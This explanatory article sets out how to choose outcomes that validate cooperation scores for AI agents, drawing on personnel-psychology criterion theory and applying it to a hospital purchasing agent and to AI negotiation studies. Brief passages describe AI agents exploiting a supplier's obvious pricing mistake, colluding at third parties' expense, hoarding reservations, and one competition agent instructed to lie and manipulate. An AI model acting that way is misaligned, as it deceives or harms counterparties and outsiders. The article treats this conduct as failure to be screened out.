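# Choosing the outcomes that a cooperation score for AI agents should predict

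## What a criterion is and how it can go wrong

A cooperation score sums up in one number how cooperatively an AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf, behaves in a test. The test is often a set of economic games, small artificial situations in which players win or lose points depending on whether they share, keep their word or take advantage of one another. People who use the score usually care about something else, such as how the agent will behave when it negotiates a contract with a stranger's agent. To check whether the score predicts this, someone has to compare it with how the agents' real dealings turn out. The outcome observed outside the test is the criterion.

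Choosing a criterion is harder than it looks. Personnel psychologists, who test job applicants, have argued about criteria for roughly a century, and most of their vocabulary applies unchanged to AI agents.

### A hiring test and the job

Suppose a firm gives 400 applicants a written test, hires them all, and later sorts them by how well they do the job. The test result is the score, and later job performance is the criterion. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991), part of a report on the US military's attempt to measure how well soldiers do their jobs, gives invented figures for a case like this. Of the 100 people with low test scores, 47 perform unacceptably, compared with 16 of the 200 with middling scores and 2 of the 100 with high scores. Fifteen of the high scorers do superior work, compared with 2 of the low scorers.

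A correlation summarizes all this in one number, which runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect positive one). Here it is 0.40. Psychologists call the correlation between score and criterion a validity coefficient. It is calculated across everyone who took the test or, for a cooperation score, across the agents. The Council remarks that a value of about this size would not be unusual in practice. A test with this validity is useful but far from exact. If the firm numbers the three test levels 1 to 3 and the four performance levels 1 to 4, performance rises by an average of 0.45 levels for each step up in test level. But 13 of the 100 low scorers do above-average or superior work, and a firm that rejected every low scorer would lose them.

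Real employers can observe job performance only among the people they hired, and if they used the test to hire, most of the low scorers are missing. That usually makes the correlation between test scores and performance smaller than it would be among all applicants.

The arithmetic is the same whatever "superior" means. If the firm had sorted its workers by how much their managers liked them, the same steps would still have produced a validity coefficient, perhaps a higher one. This is why the Council holds that a validity study's implications depend first on the quality of the criterion and only then on the strength of the correlation.

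### Two overlapping circles

The conceptual criterion is a statement in words of what the firm would ideally like to know about its workers. Robert Thorndike, who wrote a standard work on personnel selection in 1949, called it the ultimate criterion and defined it as "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection or training". Nobody can count or score it directly, so the firm records a measured criterion instead, such as grades, sales or ratings. The two never match completely.

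In a diagram of two partly overlapping circles, the left circle contains everything that belongs to the conceptual criterion, and the right circle contains everything that raises or lowers the measured criterion. The overlap is the measure's relevance, the part of the desired performance that it captures. The rest of the left circle is criterion deficiency, the things that matter but that the measure leaves out. The rest of the right circle is criterion contamination, the things that affect the measure but have nothing to do with what the firm wanted to know.

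Jay Brown's textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* applies the two circles to an administrative assistant's job. Typing speed, punctuality and dealings with clients are in the overlap, because the employer cares about them and measures them. Filing efficiency, written and oral communication and creativity are on the left, because the employer cares about them but does not measure them. The assistant's looks and how much the boss likes the assistant are on the right, because they affect the measure but are not part of doing the job well.

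Brown defines relevance as the percentage of variation in the conceptual criterion that the measured criterion accounts for, so a measure that correlated 0.70 with the conceptual criterion would have a relevance of 49 percent. This definition is clear but almost impossible to apply, because there are no data on the conceptual criterion. Gottfredson (1991) identifies this difficulty in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*. An employer can check a test against a criterion, but generally has no further standard against which to check the criterion itself. The criterion's relevance remains a judgement based on some theory of which kinds of work help the organisation.

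### Grades, sales and supervisors

Training grades are a convenient criterion because they are available early and for every trainee. But they mostly come from written tests, so they are contaminated by depending more on verbal ability than the job does. They also tend to be deficient because they leave out the handling of equipment.

The National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991) describes a large test, from the Second World War, of whether this matters. The US Army Air Force sent 1,311 men into pilot training without regard to their aptitude scores. Slightly more than 70 percent failed to finish. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed, compared with 23.9 percent in the highest. The tests were excellent predictors of training success.

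The Navy then looked at combat. Starting in the autumn of 1944, its psychologists asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not. According to the final report, published in 1950, none of the tests devised to predict training success predicted the combat measures to any marked degree. The Army Air Force programme, which used strike photographs, administrative records and ratings, had the same result.

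The pilots named 4,325 men, and only 40 percent of those received more than one nomination, so for most of them the criterion was a single colleague's opinion. Men who had failed training were also absent from the combat sample. Both facts would lower the correlations, so it is hard to say how much of the failure to predict combat performance was due to the tests. The study does rule out the assumption that a test that predicts grades will predict job performance about equally well.

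Sales figures can be a poor criterion even though they come from the job itself. *Procedures in Employment Psychology* (Bingham and Freyd, 1926) describes a national company that gave its salesmen a battery of tests, planning to compare the scores with the auditor's record of commissions. The investigators realized only afterwards that commissions were not a fair measure of selling ability, because territories differed grossly and the quotas had no sound basis. A mediocre salesman in a rich district could out-earn a good one in a poor district. They turned to ratings, but the branch managers and head-office executives disagreed. The only remaining option was length of service, which the executives did not think much of. The company dropped the study "for lack of a sound criterion".

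Their own rule was that output is by far the best criterion where it depends mainly on the worker's ability and persistence. The salesmen's output did not meet that condition. Even where output does meet it, output usually leaves something out. Brown points out that a worker with average output may be unusually good at helping colleagues or solving problems, which the production record will not show.

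Supervisors' ratings can in principle cover all of that. They are also cheap and available for nearly any job, and outside the military they have been the most common criterion for validating hiring tests. But Bingham and Freyd ranked them as the least dependable criterion. Raters disagree with each other, and how much they like a worker affects their ratings. *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching note from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), describes a worse case, in which a supervisor learns that someone got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that person's decisions at work. That rating may reflect the test score as much as the decisions, so part of any correlation between the test and the rating would come from the supervisor knowing the score.

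### How the field came to see the problem

Early personnel researchers mostly took criteria for granted. Employers came to them with high accident rates and workers who kept leaving, so the outcome to predict seemed obvious and researchers concentrated on finding tests. By mid-century, Gottfredson writes, the field had produced hundreds of validity studies, which made it clear that researchers had taken much greater care over the tests than over the criteria. John Jenkins, the Navy captain who led the combat study, had made the same complaint in 1946, when he wrote that he thought a search of the literature from 1920 to 1940 would turn up hundreds of articles on building predictors and almost nothing on what they were supposed to predict. In *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias* (1950), Brogden and Taylor observed that psychologists were known for demanding validation but had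 put little effort into constructing criteria.

The field took its list of criterion faults from their paper. Besides deficiency and contamination, the list includes unequal units on the measuring scale and wrong weights when several outcomes are combined into one number. A literature review from about the same time, which the US Army Research Institute later released, shows that few criteria escaped objection. Critics objected to accident records because accidents often have causes outside the worker's control, and to pay rises because employers seldom give them for merit. One critic described grades as a hodge-podge of the student, the instructor, the course and the situation.

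Criteria then became a research subject in their own right, but this work produced no settled answer. In a well-known 1983 survey of performance measurement, Landy and Farr still called the problem one of the most vexing in the field. The US military's 1980s project developed at least 16 distinct types of measure for the job proficiency of enlisted personnel. Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, reviewed 75 years of research and described a move away from "brute prediction", which aimed only for a high correlation, towards asking what the criterion means and whose values it reflects.

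### Reliability and the attenuation formula

A criterion's reliability is a separate question from what it measures. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people (or agents) rather than chance. Brown gives the example of a typist whose measured speed is 40, 110, 50, 90 and 76 words a minute on different occasions. Typing speed may be highly relevant to the job, but we can't learn much about the typist from any one of these measurements. It is better to keep this kind of random error separate from contamination because the two have different consequences, though some textbooks, including Brown's, count it as contamination.

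Random error lowers a validity coefficient by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the criterion)

The formula assumes that every observed value is a true value plus an error, and that the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other. On average, the errors then add nothing to the covariance (the extent to which score and criterion move together), but they widen the spread of each measure. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two spreads, so it shrinks. Reliability is true variance divided by total variance, so each spread grows by a factor of one over the square root of that measure's reliability, which gives the formula.

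If the true correlation is 0.50, the test is perfectly reliable and the criterion has a reliability of 0.36, the observed correlation is 0.50 × √(1.00 × 0.36) = 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. The share of variation explained falls from 25 percent to 9 percent, although the test is unchanged. Even a test that correlated perfectly with the true outcome would show a correlation of only 0.60 with this criterion.

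A researcher can reverse the formula, dividing 0.30 by 0.60 to recover the 0.50. This correction is accurate only if the reliability estimate is. Someone who wrongly estimated the criterion's reliability at 0.25 would divide 0.30 by 0.50, the square root of 0.25, and report 0.60.

Correcting for noise does not make different criteria agree. Brown cites a 1995 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) in which Bommer and colleagues compared objective records of workers' performance with subjective ratings. The corrected correlation was 0.389. It would be close to 1 if the two kinds of measure differed only by random error.

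### Why bias can favour the wrong test

An unreliable criterion lowers the validity coefficient of every test by the same factor, so the same test still comes out best. Gottfredson argues that, given enough data, an employer using a less reliable criterion will choose the same tests and the same applicants as one using a more reliable criterion, provided both criteria measure the same kind of performance. A deficient or contaminated criterion can change which test comes out best.

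For example, suppose a firm wants salespeople who win orders and keep customers. It values the two equally, and they vary independently from person to person. Test A correlates 0.50 with winning orders and 0.20 with keeping customers. Test B correlates 0.60 with winning orders and −0.20 with keeping customers, perhaps because pushy people do well on it. A test's correlation with performance on the whole job is the sum of its two correlations divided by √2, which is 0.49 for A and 0.28 for B. Test A is therefore the better choice, but the firm does not know these figures and has to rely on whatever criterion it can measure.

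| What the firm measures | Test A | Test B | Test it would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole job, without error | 0.49 | 0.28 | A |
| The whole job, with reliability 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.17 | A |
| Orders only | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| The whole job mixed equally with richness of territory, where high scorers on B got the better territories | 0.35 | 0.55 | B |

The criterion in the third row is deficient because it omits customer retention, on which B's high scorers do badly. The fourth row shows contamination, assuming that B correlates 0.50 with richness of territory and A not at all. In both cases the firm gets a respectable validity coefficient for B, the worse test, but that coefficient is about twice its true value.

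Contamination does not always do this. If the firm had handed out territories at random, the fourth row would show 0.35 for A and 0.20 for B, and territory would have acted like any other noise. Contaminants are dangerous when they are related to the test. The supervisor who has seen the test results is an extreme case, because the contaminant is the test score itself. Similarly, the National Research Council notes that deficiency does the most harm when the omitted part of the job is related to the tests being compared.

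Noise can still mislead the firm in a small sample. With 50 salespeople, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.14, roughly the gap between 0.30 and 0.17, so the firm could easily pick B by chance. Testing more people would fix this, but in the last two rows it would only make the firm more confident in B.

Gottfredson adds that in practice it is difficult to know whether a criterion has substantial biases, or whether they are related to the test. The firm cannot detect them from the validity coefficient, which can be the same for a relevant criterion and a contaminated one. It has to consider each thing its measure omits and each other thing that affects the measure, and ask whether high and low scorers on the test would differ in that respect.

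## Stating in words what the cooperation score should predict

The first step in choosing a criterion for a cooperation score is to write down the conceptual criterion before looking at what data exist. Without a statement of what a measure is supposed to cover, one cannot tell what it leaves out. Gottfredson notes that critics from Jenkins onwards accused personnel researchers of using whichever criterion was most readily available. She calls "criteria for what?" a useful guiding question, because the right measure depends largely on what the organisation is trying to achieve.

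Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to buy supplies such as gloves and syringes, and the agent negotiates with the suppliers' agents. The hospital wants to know whether a cooperation score would help it choose between purchasing agents. It already records prices, delivery dates and the share of negotiations that end in an order, so it could correlate the score with one of these. But an agent can get a low price by finding a saving for both sides or by misleading the supplier. The hospital has to decide which of these it would call cooperation, and it can't learn that from more records.

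### What counts as cooperating

In many experiments, cooperating means bearing a cost for the benefit of a group. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) play a public goods game. In each round, three players separately decide whether to pay 10 points into a pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by a factor *r* and divide it equally among all three players, including any who paid nothing:

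player's payoff = *r* × total paid in ÷ 3 − what the player paid in

If *r* is 2 and everyone contributes, each player gains 10 points. If one player keeps their points, that player gains 13.3 and the other two gain 3.3 each. Keeping the points is always better for the individual player, because contributing 10 points returns only 6.7 to them.

Huynh and colleagues used factors of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. At a factor of 1.1, a player who pays loses 6.3 points and raises the group's total by 1. At 2.9, the player loses 0.3 points and raises the total by 19. Paying at 1.1 is therefore more cooperative if cooperation means sacrifice, while paying at 2.9 is more cooperative if it means making the group better off.

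*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes cooperation as agents finding ways to improve their joint welfare. If the hospital's agent discovers that the hospital could take one delivery a month instead of four, and the two sides share the saving on transport, it has cooperated without giving anything up. If it only concedes $500 on the price, it has made a sacrifice, but the two sides together are no better off financially.

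Joint welfare does not cover how the parties divide the gain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier when the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash. An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. If the hospital would pay up to $50,000 for a year's gloves and the supplier would accept as little as $40,000, every price in between is on the frontier. By this definition, neither a sale at $45,000 nor one at $40,100 is a conflict, although at $40,100 the supplier gets only $100 of the $10,000 gain. Anyone who cares about the split has to add it to the criterion.

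Cooperation can also mean reciprocating, which is treating others as they treat you. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measured this in repeated games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after the other player had defected (refused to cooperate). Llama 3.3 70B cooperated less often after cooperation (14.3 percent) than after defection (22.2 percent). A strong reciprocator will look very cooperative among cooperators and very uncooperative among defectors. Reciprocating is good behaviour if the hospital wants an agent that stops making concessions to suppliers who take advantage of it, but not if it wants an agent that stays generous.

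### Loyalty to the hospital and fairness to the supplier

Hammond and colleagues call the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts its principal. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" coordination, between an agent and its principal, from "horizontal" coordination, between several principals whose preferences all count. If a hospital's agent wants exactly what the hospital wants, the vertical problem is solved, but we still don't know how the agent will treat suppliers. Similarly, Hammond and colleagues point out that agents perfectly aligned with their own principals can still end up in conflict, because the principals want different things.

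Loyalty to the hospital and fairness to the supplier often call for the same action, as with the monthly deliveries. They conflict over price, because every extra dollar for the hospital comes from the supplier, and they can also conflict over information. Suppose the supplier's agent quotes $4,000 for a $40,000 order, having obviously dropped a zero. An agent that cared only about the hospital's costs would accept at once, while a fair one would query the figure. The query may well serve the hospital's long-term interests too, if it needs the same supplier next year. But some conflict remains even when those interests are counted. If a test counts generosity as cooperation, the high scorers may be agents that give away the hospital's money.

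The answer also depends on who chooses the criterion. Dafoe and colleagues contrast an individual's perspective with that of a social planner, who cares about the welfare of everyone in the interaction. The hospital can reasonably take the individual's perspective and put its own interests first. The operator of an online marketplace, or a regulator, has reason to count the supplier's gains as much as the hospital's.

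Both sides of a deal may have no reason to protect people outside it. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. A hospital's purchasing agent could do the same with syringes in a shortage, and other hospitals would go without. The agents on both sides might also collude, meaning that they cooperate at someone else's expense. Whoever writes the criterion has to specify whether outcomes for these third parties count.

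### Willingness, ability and results

An agent can fail to cooperate because it doesn't want to or because it can't. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) separates how far agents want to cooperate from whether they have the capabilities and conditions to do so. Hammond and colleagues showed how much ability can matter by training one copy of a language model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as Americans do, and another to follow an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Both copies had learned to give way, so unwillingness did not cause the failure. *CooperBench* (2026) reports a similar loss among coding agents, which did much worse working together than a single agent did with the same total workload.

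If the hospital uses completed purchases as its criterion, it will measure both willingness to cooperate and ability. A test of willingness might correlate only weakly with that criterion because some willing agents are bad at arithmetic, and the hospital could wrongly conclude that the test was useless. The hospital also cannot assume that willingness and ability will improve together. Hammond and colleagues expect better general abilities to reduce coordination failures between agents with the same goal, but they warn that greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse.

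An agent can also be too willing to cooperate. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, rate cooperativeness on a scale from −3, a refusal to work with others whatever the cost, to +3, extreme over-cooperation. At the midpoint, the agent follows its mandate, cooperating when joint work raises the expected value and declining when it doesn't. In one example, the best split of a job is 50 files for each partner, and an agent that takes on 90 to help its partner risks a crash. So far they have checked only how closely one language model's ratings of the test items match the target levels another model used when writing them, and have not tested whether the items predict anything.

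The validity coefficient can be misleading with a scale like this. If agents at −2, 0 and +2 get results of 1, 5 and 1, the score predicts the result perfectly but the correlation is zero, because the relationship is not linear. Someone who believes an agent can be too cooperative should say so in the conceptual criterion and then look for a curve in the data.

Another choice is whether the score should predict what the agent does or what happens as a result. Gottfredson lists the choice between behavioural and economic measures among the field's long-running debates. In a game, the rules fix the payoff for every combination of moves, but in purchasing, an agent can make an honest and sensible offer and still lose the deal because the supplier's factory has closed. The agent has more control over its behaviour than over the results, but the results are closer to what the hospital is paying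 for. A criterion that counted behaviour such as polite messages and small concessions could also reward an agent that achieved nothing.

### What a large battery of games measures

Affonso's study, published in April 2026, is one of the largest attempts to score models in this way. It covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Ten are classed as cooperation games, and the rest as games of coordination, fairness, strategic depth, trust, competition, negotiation or risk. Most games last ten rounds. In each round, the model reads the rules and the history so far, then chooses between options with neutral labels such as J and F. In the best-known cooperation game, the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

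The cooperation rate, the share of choices that were cooperative, ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, a small model from OpenAI, to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These two models did not face the same set of opponents. Nine of the more advanced models played only against fixed strategies, once for each combination, while the other 16 also played each other. The difference in opponents hardly matters for GPT-5 Nano, since it cooperated only 2.1 percent of the time even after its opponent had cooperated. It matters more for models in the middle of the range, particularly those that reciprocate.

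Affonso's most relevant finding for the hospital is that models demanded between 32 and 51 percent of the total in negotiation games, regardless of their cooperation rate. Affonso concludes that cooperation and bargaining are separate dimensions, but also reports that Anthropic's models, which cooperated most, tended to demand less than OpenAI's newest ones, so there may be some link. Even so, the hospital could not assume from an agent's cooperation rate that it would negotiate moderately.

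The average also hides what models do under pressure. Gemini 3 Pro, from Google, cooperated about 56 percent of the time overall. It cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may simply not reason backwards from the end of the game. A hospital that cares about the last order before a contract expires would learn more from the final round than from the average. Huynh and colleagues found that cooperation shifted with the stakes when they multiplied all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10, even though this leaves the best strategy unchanged. Cooperation also differed between English and Vietnamese prompts, sometimes by as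 much as it differed between models.

Another question is whether the score describes a model or the product built on it. Affonso gave the models he tested little more than the rules of a game. He had planned to vary the cover story, the goal and the personality in the instructions, but did not do so at scale. The hospital will use a product that gives a model instructions such as "never pay more than last year", a memory of past orders and a spending limit. These additions can matter a great deal. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 25 teams wrote code around the same language model, and the resulting agents haggled, formed alliances and organized strikes in simulated stories. Five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent, while most did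 about the same or worse.

Changing the model inside a product can matter just as much. In Affonso's games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 percent. If a vendor replaces one with the other, the hospital has a different agent, even if the product's name stays the same.

Affonso calls for tests of whether these tendencies carry over to natural-language dealings with real economic stakes. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compares the play of 41 models in the games with their teamwork on scientific tasks.

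### The hospital's conceptual criterion

The hospital can now write its conceptual criterion:

> The purchasing agent, running with the model, instructions and controls that the hospital actually uses, finds and completes purchases that leave both the hospital and the supplier better off than they would be without a deal. It seeks good terms for the hospital, but it does not lie to suppliers, take advantage of their obvious mistakes or break its commitments. It does not get deals by shifting costs onto patients, other hospitals or anyone else outside the deal. It behaves this way in routine orders, in shortages and at the end of a contract, and it stops making concessions to suppliers who exploit them.

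This wording puts the hospital first but limits what the agent may do on its behalf. A marketplace operator would probably replace "good terms for the hospital" with something about a fair split. The wording also requires both ability and willingness, so an honest agent that never completes a purchase would fail. Because it covers both results (the purchases) and behaviour (the honesty), no single figure in the hospital's records can measure all of it.

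The hospital can test the wording on invented cases before it collects any data. The agent that accepts the $4,000 quote fails. But suppose a supplier's agent accidentally reveals that it must sell its stock by Friday, and the hospital's agent uses this to push the price down almost to the supplier's minimum. The hospital's agent has not lied or broken a promise, and the supplier's slip was not a mistake about the price, so it is unclear whether the ban on exploiting "obvious mistakes" applies. If the hospital objects to this kind of bargaining, it should rewrite the sentence now, before it knows which agents do it.

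## Measuring joint surplus and completed deals

The hospital's conceptual criterion asks for purchases that leave both the hospital and the supplier better off than they would be without a deal. Joint surplus, the total gain that the parties make over having no deal, comes closest to this. It is hard to measure because it depends on what the deal was worth to each side. Completed deals are far easier to count and could be used as a substitute, but an agent can complete more deals and create less surplus.

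### Reservation values

Suppose a case of syringes is worth $100 to the hospital and costs the supplier $60 to provide, and neither side has another offer. The hospital's reservation value, the worst terms it should accept before walking away, is $100. The supplier's is $60. Both sides can accept any price from $60 to $100, a range that negotiation researchers call the zone of possible agreement. At a price *p*, the gains are:

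hospital's gain + supplier's gain = (100 − *p*) + (*p* − 60) = 40

The price cancels out, so the joint surplus is $40 anywhere in the range.

Reservation values depend on the alternatives as well as on the goods. If the hospital could buy the same case elsewhere for $85, it should pay this supplier no more than $85, and a deal between them would add only $25 of joint surplus.

The agents can also increase the joint surplus. Suppose early delivery is worth an extra $30 to the hospital, which is running short, and costs the supplier an extra $10. A deal that includes early delivery is worth $130 to the hospital and costs the supplier $70, so the joint surplus is $60. To find the extra $20, one agent has to bring up delivery and the other has to give a useful answer.

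Suppose the case costs the supplier $110 and early delivery is not available. No price suits both sides, so the agents should walk away. If they sign at $105, they complete a deal but each side loses $5, for a joint loss of $10. If early delivery were available on the same terms as before, the deal would be worth $130 and cost $120, and an agent that walked away without asking about delivery would have missed a joint gain of $10.

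### The efficiency ratio

A large order usually has more surplus available than a small one, so dollar amounts are hard to compare. Researchers therefore often divide by the maximum:

efficiency ratio = joint surplus achieved ÷ largest joint surplus available

When early delivery is possible, a deal that covers only the price has a ratio of 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67. A deal with early delivery has a ratio of 1, and the ratio is 0 if the agents reach no deal.

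*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) instead divides the total value of the outcome to all parties by the total value of the best possible outcome. The two formulas agree if having no deal is worth nothing to anyone. Otherwise, the total-value formula counts what the principals already had toward the agents' score. If the two sides' fallback options are worth $40 together and the agents reach an outcome worth $70 when $100 was possible, the total-value ratio is 0.70, but the ratio of gains is (70 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 0.50.

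The ratio is undefined when no surplus is available, as with the supplier whose cost is $110. Dropping these cases excludes negotiations in which an agent can do damage by signing. It is safer to also record the surplus lost, which is the largest available surplus minus the surplus achieved. In the supplier example, this is $0 for an agent that walks away and $10 for one that signs.

Averaging the ratios can also mislead when orders differ in size. Suppose an agent secures all of the $10 available in each of nine small orders but fails to close a tenth order with $1,000 available. Its average ratio is 0.90, but it secured only $90 of a possible $1,090, or 8 percent. A hospital that cares about money should divide the total secured by the total available. A researcher who wants to know how the agent usually behaves may prefer the average.

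### What joint surplus omits and what distorts it

The price cancels out of joint surplus, so an agent that always pushes suppliers to their minimum gets the same joint surplus as one that splits the gain evenly, as long as both close their deals. Splits can be very uneven. *LLM Rationalis?*, a comparison of human negotiators with four language models, found that the models tended to anchor at the extremes of the zone of possible agreement, regardless of their bargaining power.

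Joint surplus also omits how the agents reached the deal. If the supplier honours the mistaken $4,000 quote for a $40,000 order, the hospital gains what the supplier loses, and the joint surplus is the same as at the correct price. It leaves out harm to anyone outside the deal too.

Bargaining skill affects joint surplus too. *PieArena* (2026) tests language models on cases from a business school's negotiation course, and reports that GPT-5 matched or outperformed students who had taken a semester of instruction. Software that structured the agents' negotiation helped weaker models a lot and the strongest ones less. Skill is relevant for the hospital, whose conceptual criterion covers ability as well as willingness. For a researcher who wants to predict only willingness, skill contaminates the outcome measure, which is a bigger problem if skilled models also do better on the cooperation test.

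When price is the only issue, every worthwhile deal that is completed has an efficiency ratio of 1 and every one that breaks down has a ratio of 0, so the average ratio is the share of worthwhile deals that the agent completes. An agent that handles price-only orders will look more efficient than one that has to negotiate delivery, storage and returns, because its negotiations are easier, much as the salesmen in rich territories looked better than those in poor ones.

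The most serious practical problem is that, outside an experiment, nobody observes both reservation values. The hospital may know its own and can record it before the talks, but the supplier has a reason to overstate its costs. If the supplier claims a cost of $75 instead of $60, the recorded surplus falls from $40 to $25. For a price-only deal, the efficiency ratio calculated from the claimed cost would still be 1, because the false cost reduces the numerator and denominator equally.

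This error may also differ between agents. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 auctions with each of two models, using rules under which a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. One model did this every time. The other did it in only 3.3 percent of trials, though its bids were usually close. The bidder who valued the item most won every auction, so the efficiency ratio was the same for both models. If agents with high cooperation scores report their costs more honestly, their deals will appear to create more surplus than other agents' deals even when the true gains are identical, which would inflate the validity coefficient.

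### The completion rate

The completion rate is the number of completed deals divided by the number of negotiations. It requires no reservation values, and a company can usually calculate it from records it already has. But it counts a bad deal as a success and a justified refusal as a failure.

Suppose the hospital's agents face 100 negotiations. In 70 of them, a deal would create $40, and in the other 30, it would destroy $10.

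| Agent | Deals completed | Good deals completed | Bad deals refused | Joint surplus | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 100 | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | $2,500 | 0.89 |
| Refuses every bad deal but misses five good ones | 65 | 65 of 70 | 30 of 30 | $2,600 | 0.93 |
| Makes no mistakes | 70 | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | $2,800 | 1.00 |

The agent that signs everything has the highest completion rate of the three but creates the least surplus. If completion rate were the criterion, a test that rewards over-cooperation (the positive end of the scale that Romero, Li and colleagues propose) would look valid. The two middle columns distinguish the agents properly, but filling them in requires the reservation values that using completion rate was meant to avoid. If almost every negotiation offers a joint gain, completion rate is a reasonable substitute.

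*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and custom-built Bayesian agents in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents, which work with explicit probabilities, extracted the most surplus, although the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. A score that counted accepted proposals would therefore have penalized the agents that gained the most.

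The completion rate also ignores the terms of the deal and whether the parties kept to it, so a contract that the supplier later breaks counts as a success. Even the number of completed deals can be wrong. Albayaydh and Zhao let agents bargain in free conversation and used software to detect agreements from the messages. After they audited the software and corrected its errors, one model's success rate was about 97 percent, and the gap they were studying was much smaller than in their first analysis. If agents differ in how clearly they state acceptance, errors like these can make some of them look less cooperative than others.

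### The AI negotiation competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to measure both joint surplus and completed deals. It reports on a competition organized at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiating agents. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract, and each agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations.

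The agents reached a deal in 75 percent of the table negotiations, 69 percent of the employment ones, 68 percent of the chair ones and 63 percent of the rental ones. Completion rates varied much more between individual agents. In the chair negotiations, they ranged from 40 to 86 percent, even though all the agents faced the same field of opponents.

GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness and pressing one's own interests). One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the instructions by hand, and agreement with the model was fairly high, at 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect. The model's ratings describe how participants told the agents to behave, not how the agents behaved in a test, so they are not cooperation scores. But like cooperation scores, they are available in advance and may predict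 several outcomes.

The researchers' regressions estimate the effect of each trait while holding the other constant. Based on their estimates for the contract negotiations, the table below shows the difference associated with a rating 50 points higher. "No clear effect" means the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Outcome | Warmth 50 points higher | Dominance 50 points higher |
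|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | about 76 percent instead of 69 | no clear effect |
| Value created by both sides, all negotiations | +274 points | no clear effect |
| Value created by both sides, completed deals only | no clear effect | −6 points |
| Agent's own points, all negotiations | +130 | no clear effect |
| Agent's own points, completed deals only | −30 | +21 |
| Counterpart's satisfaction, all negotiations | +0.3 | no clear effect |
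| Counterpart's satisfaction, completed deals only | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Warm agents created more value almost entirely because they reached more deals. The total value of a completed deal barely depended on which agents made it. Completed deals were worth about 4,290 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 87 after allowing for warmth and dominance. Joint surplus as a criterion here would therefore mostly measure whether agents reached a deal, rather than how well they found mutual gains.

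Warm agents earned more for their principals across all negotiations, but less in completed deals. A company that recorded only its signed contracts would conclude that warmth reduces earnings. Warm agents may earn less in completed deals because they make larger concessions, or because they close difficult deals on less favorable terms when other agents would have lost them. Vaccaro and colleagues' averages do not separate these explanations, but in either case, leaving out failed negotiations gives the wrong answer about which agent a principal should prefer.

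The evidence on dominance is weaker than Vaccaro and colleagues suggest. They write that dominant agents tend to cause impasses, because those agents had longer conversations and longer conversations more often ended without a deal. But in their regressions, dominance has practically no effect on the completion rate. They also report that dominant agents claimed significantly more value in price negotiations. In the appendix table covering all the price negotiations, however, the standard error is about three quarters the size of the estimated effect, too large to rule out chance.

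One dominant agent that failed, "The Art of the Deal", was told to lie and manipulate, and that only winning mattered. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), counterparts routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Its instructions scored 100 for dominance but 0 for warmth, so its coldness may explain the failure. "Therapist 2.0", which scored 85 for dominance and 95 for warmth, did well on deals, value claimed, value created and satisfaction. But its friendliness didn't mean it aimed for a generous split, as its creator had told it to build rapport and then use what it learned "to get every drop of value" from the deal.

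The satisfaction ratings came from the AI agents on the other side. In a separate check on 228 cases, ratings that a language model produced from transcripts correlated 0.58 with those of the human negotiators. In the competition, the ratings averaged about 5.6 after a deal and hardly varied, so they too mostly reflected whether the agents had reached a deal.

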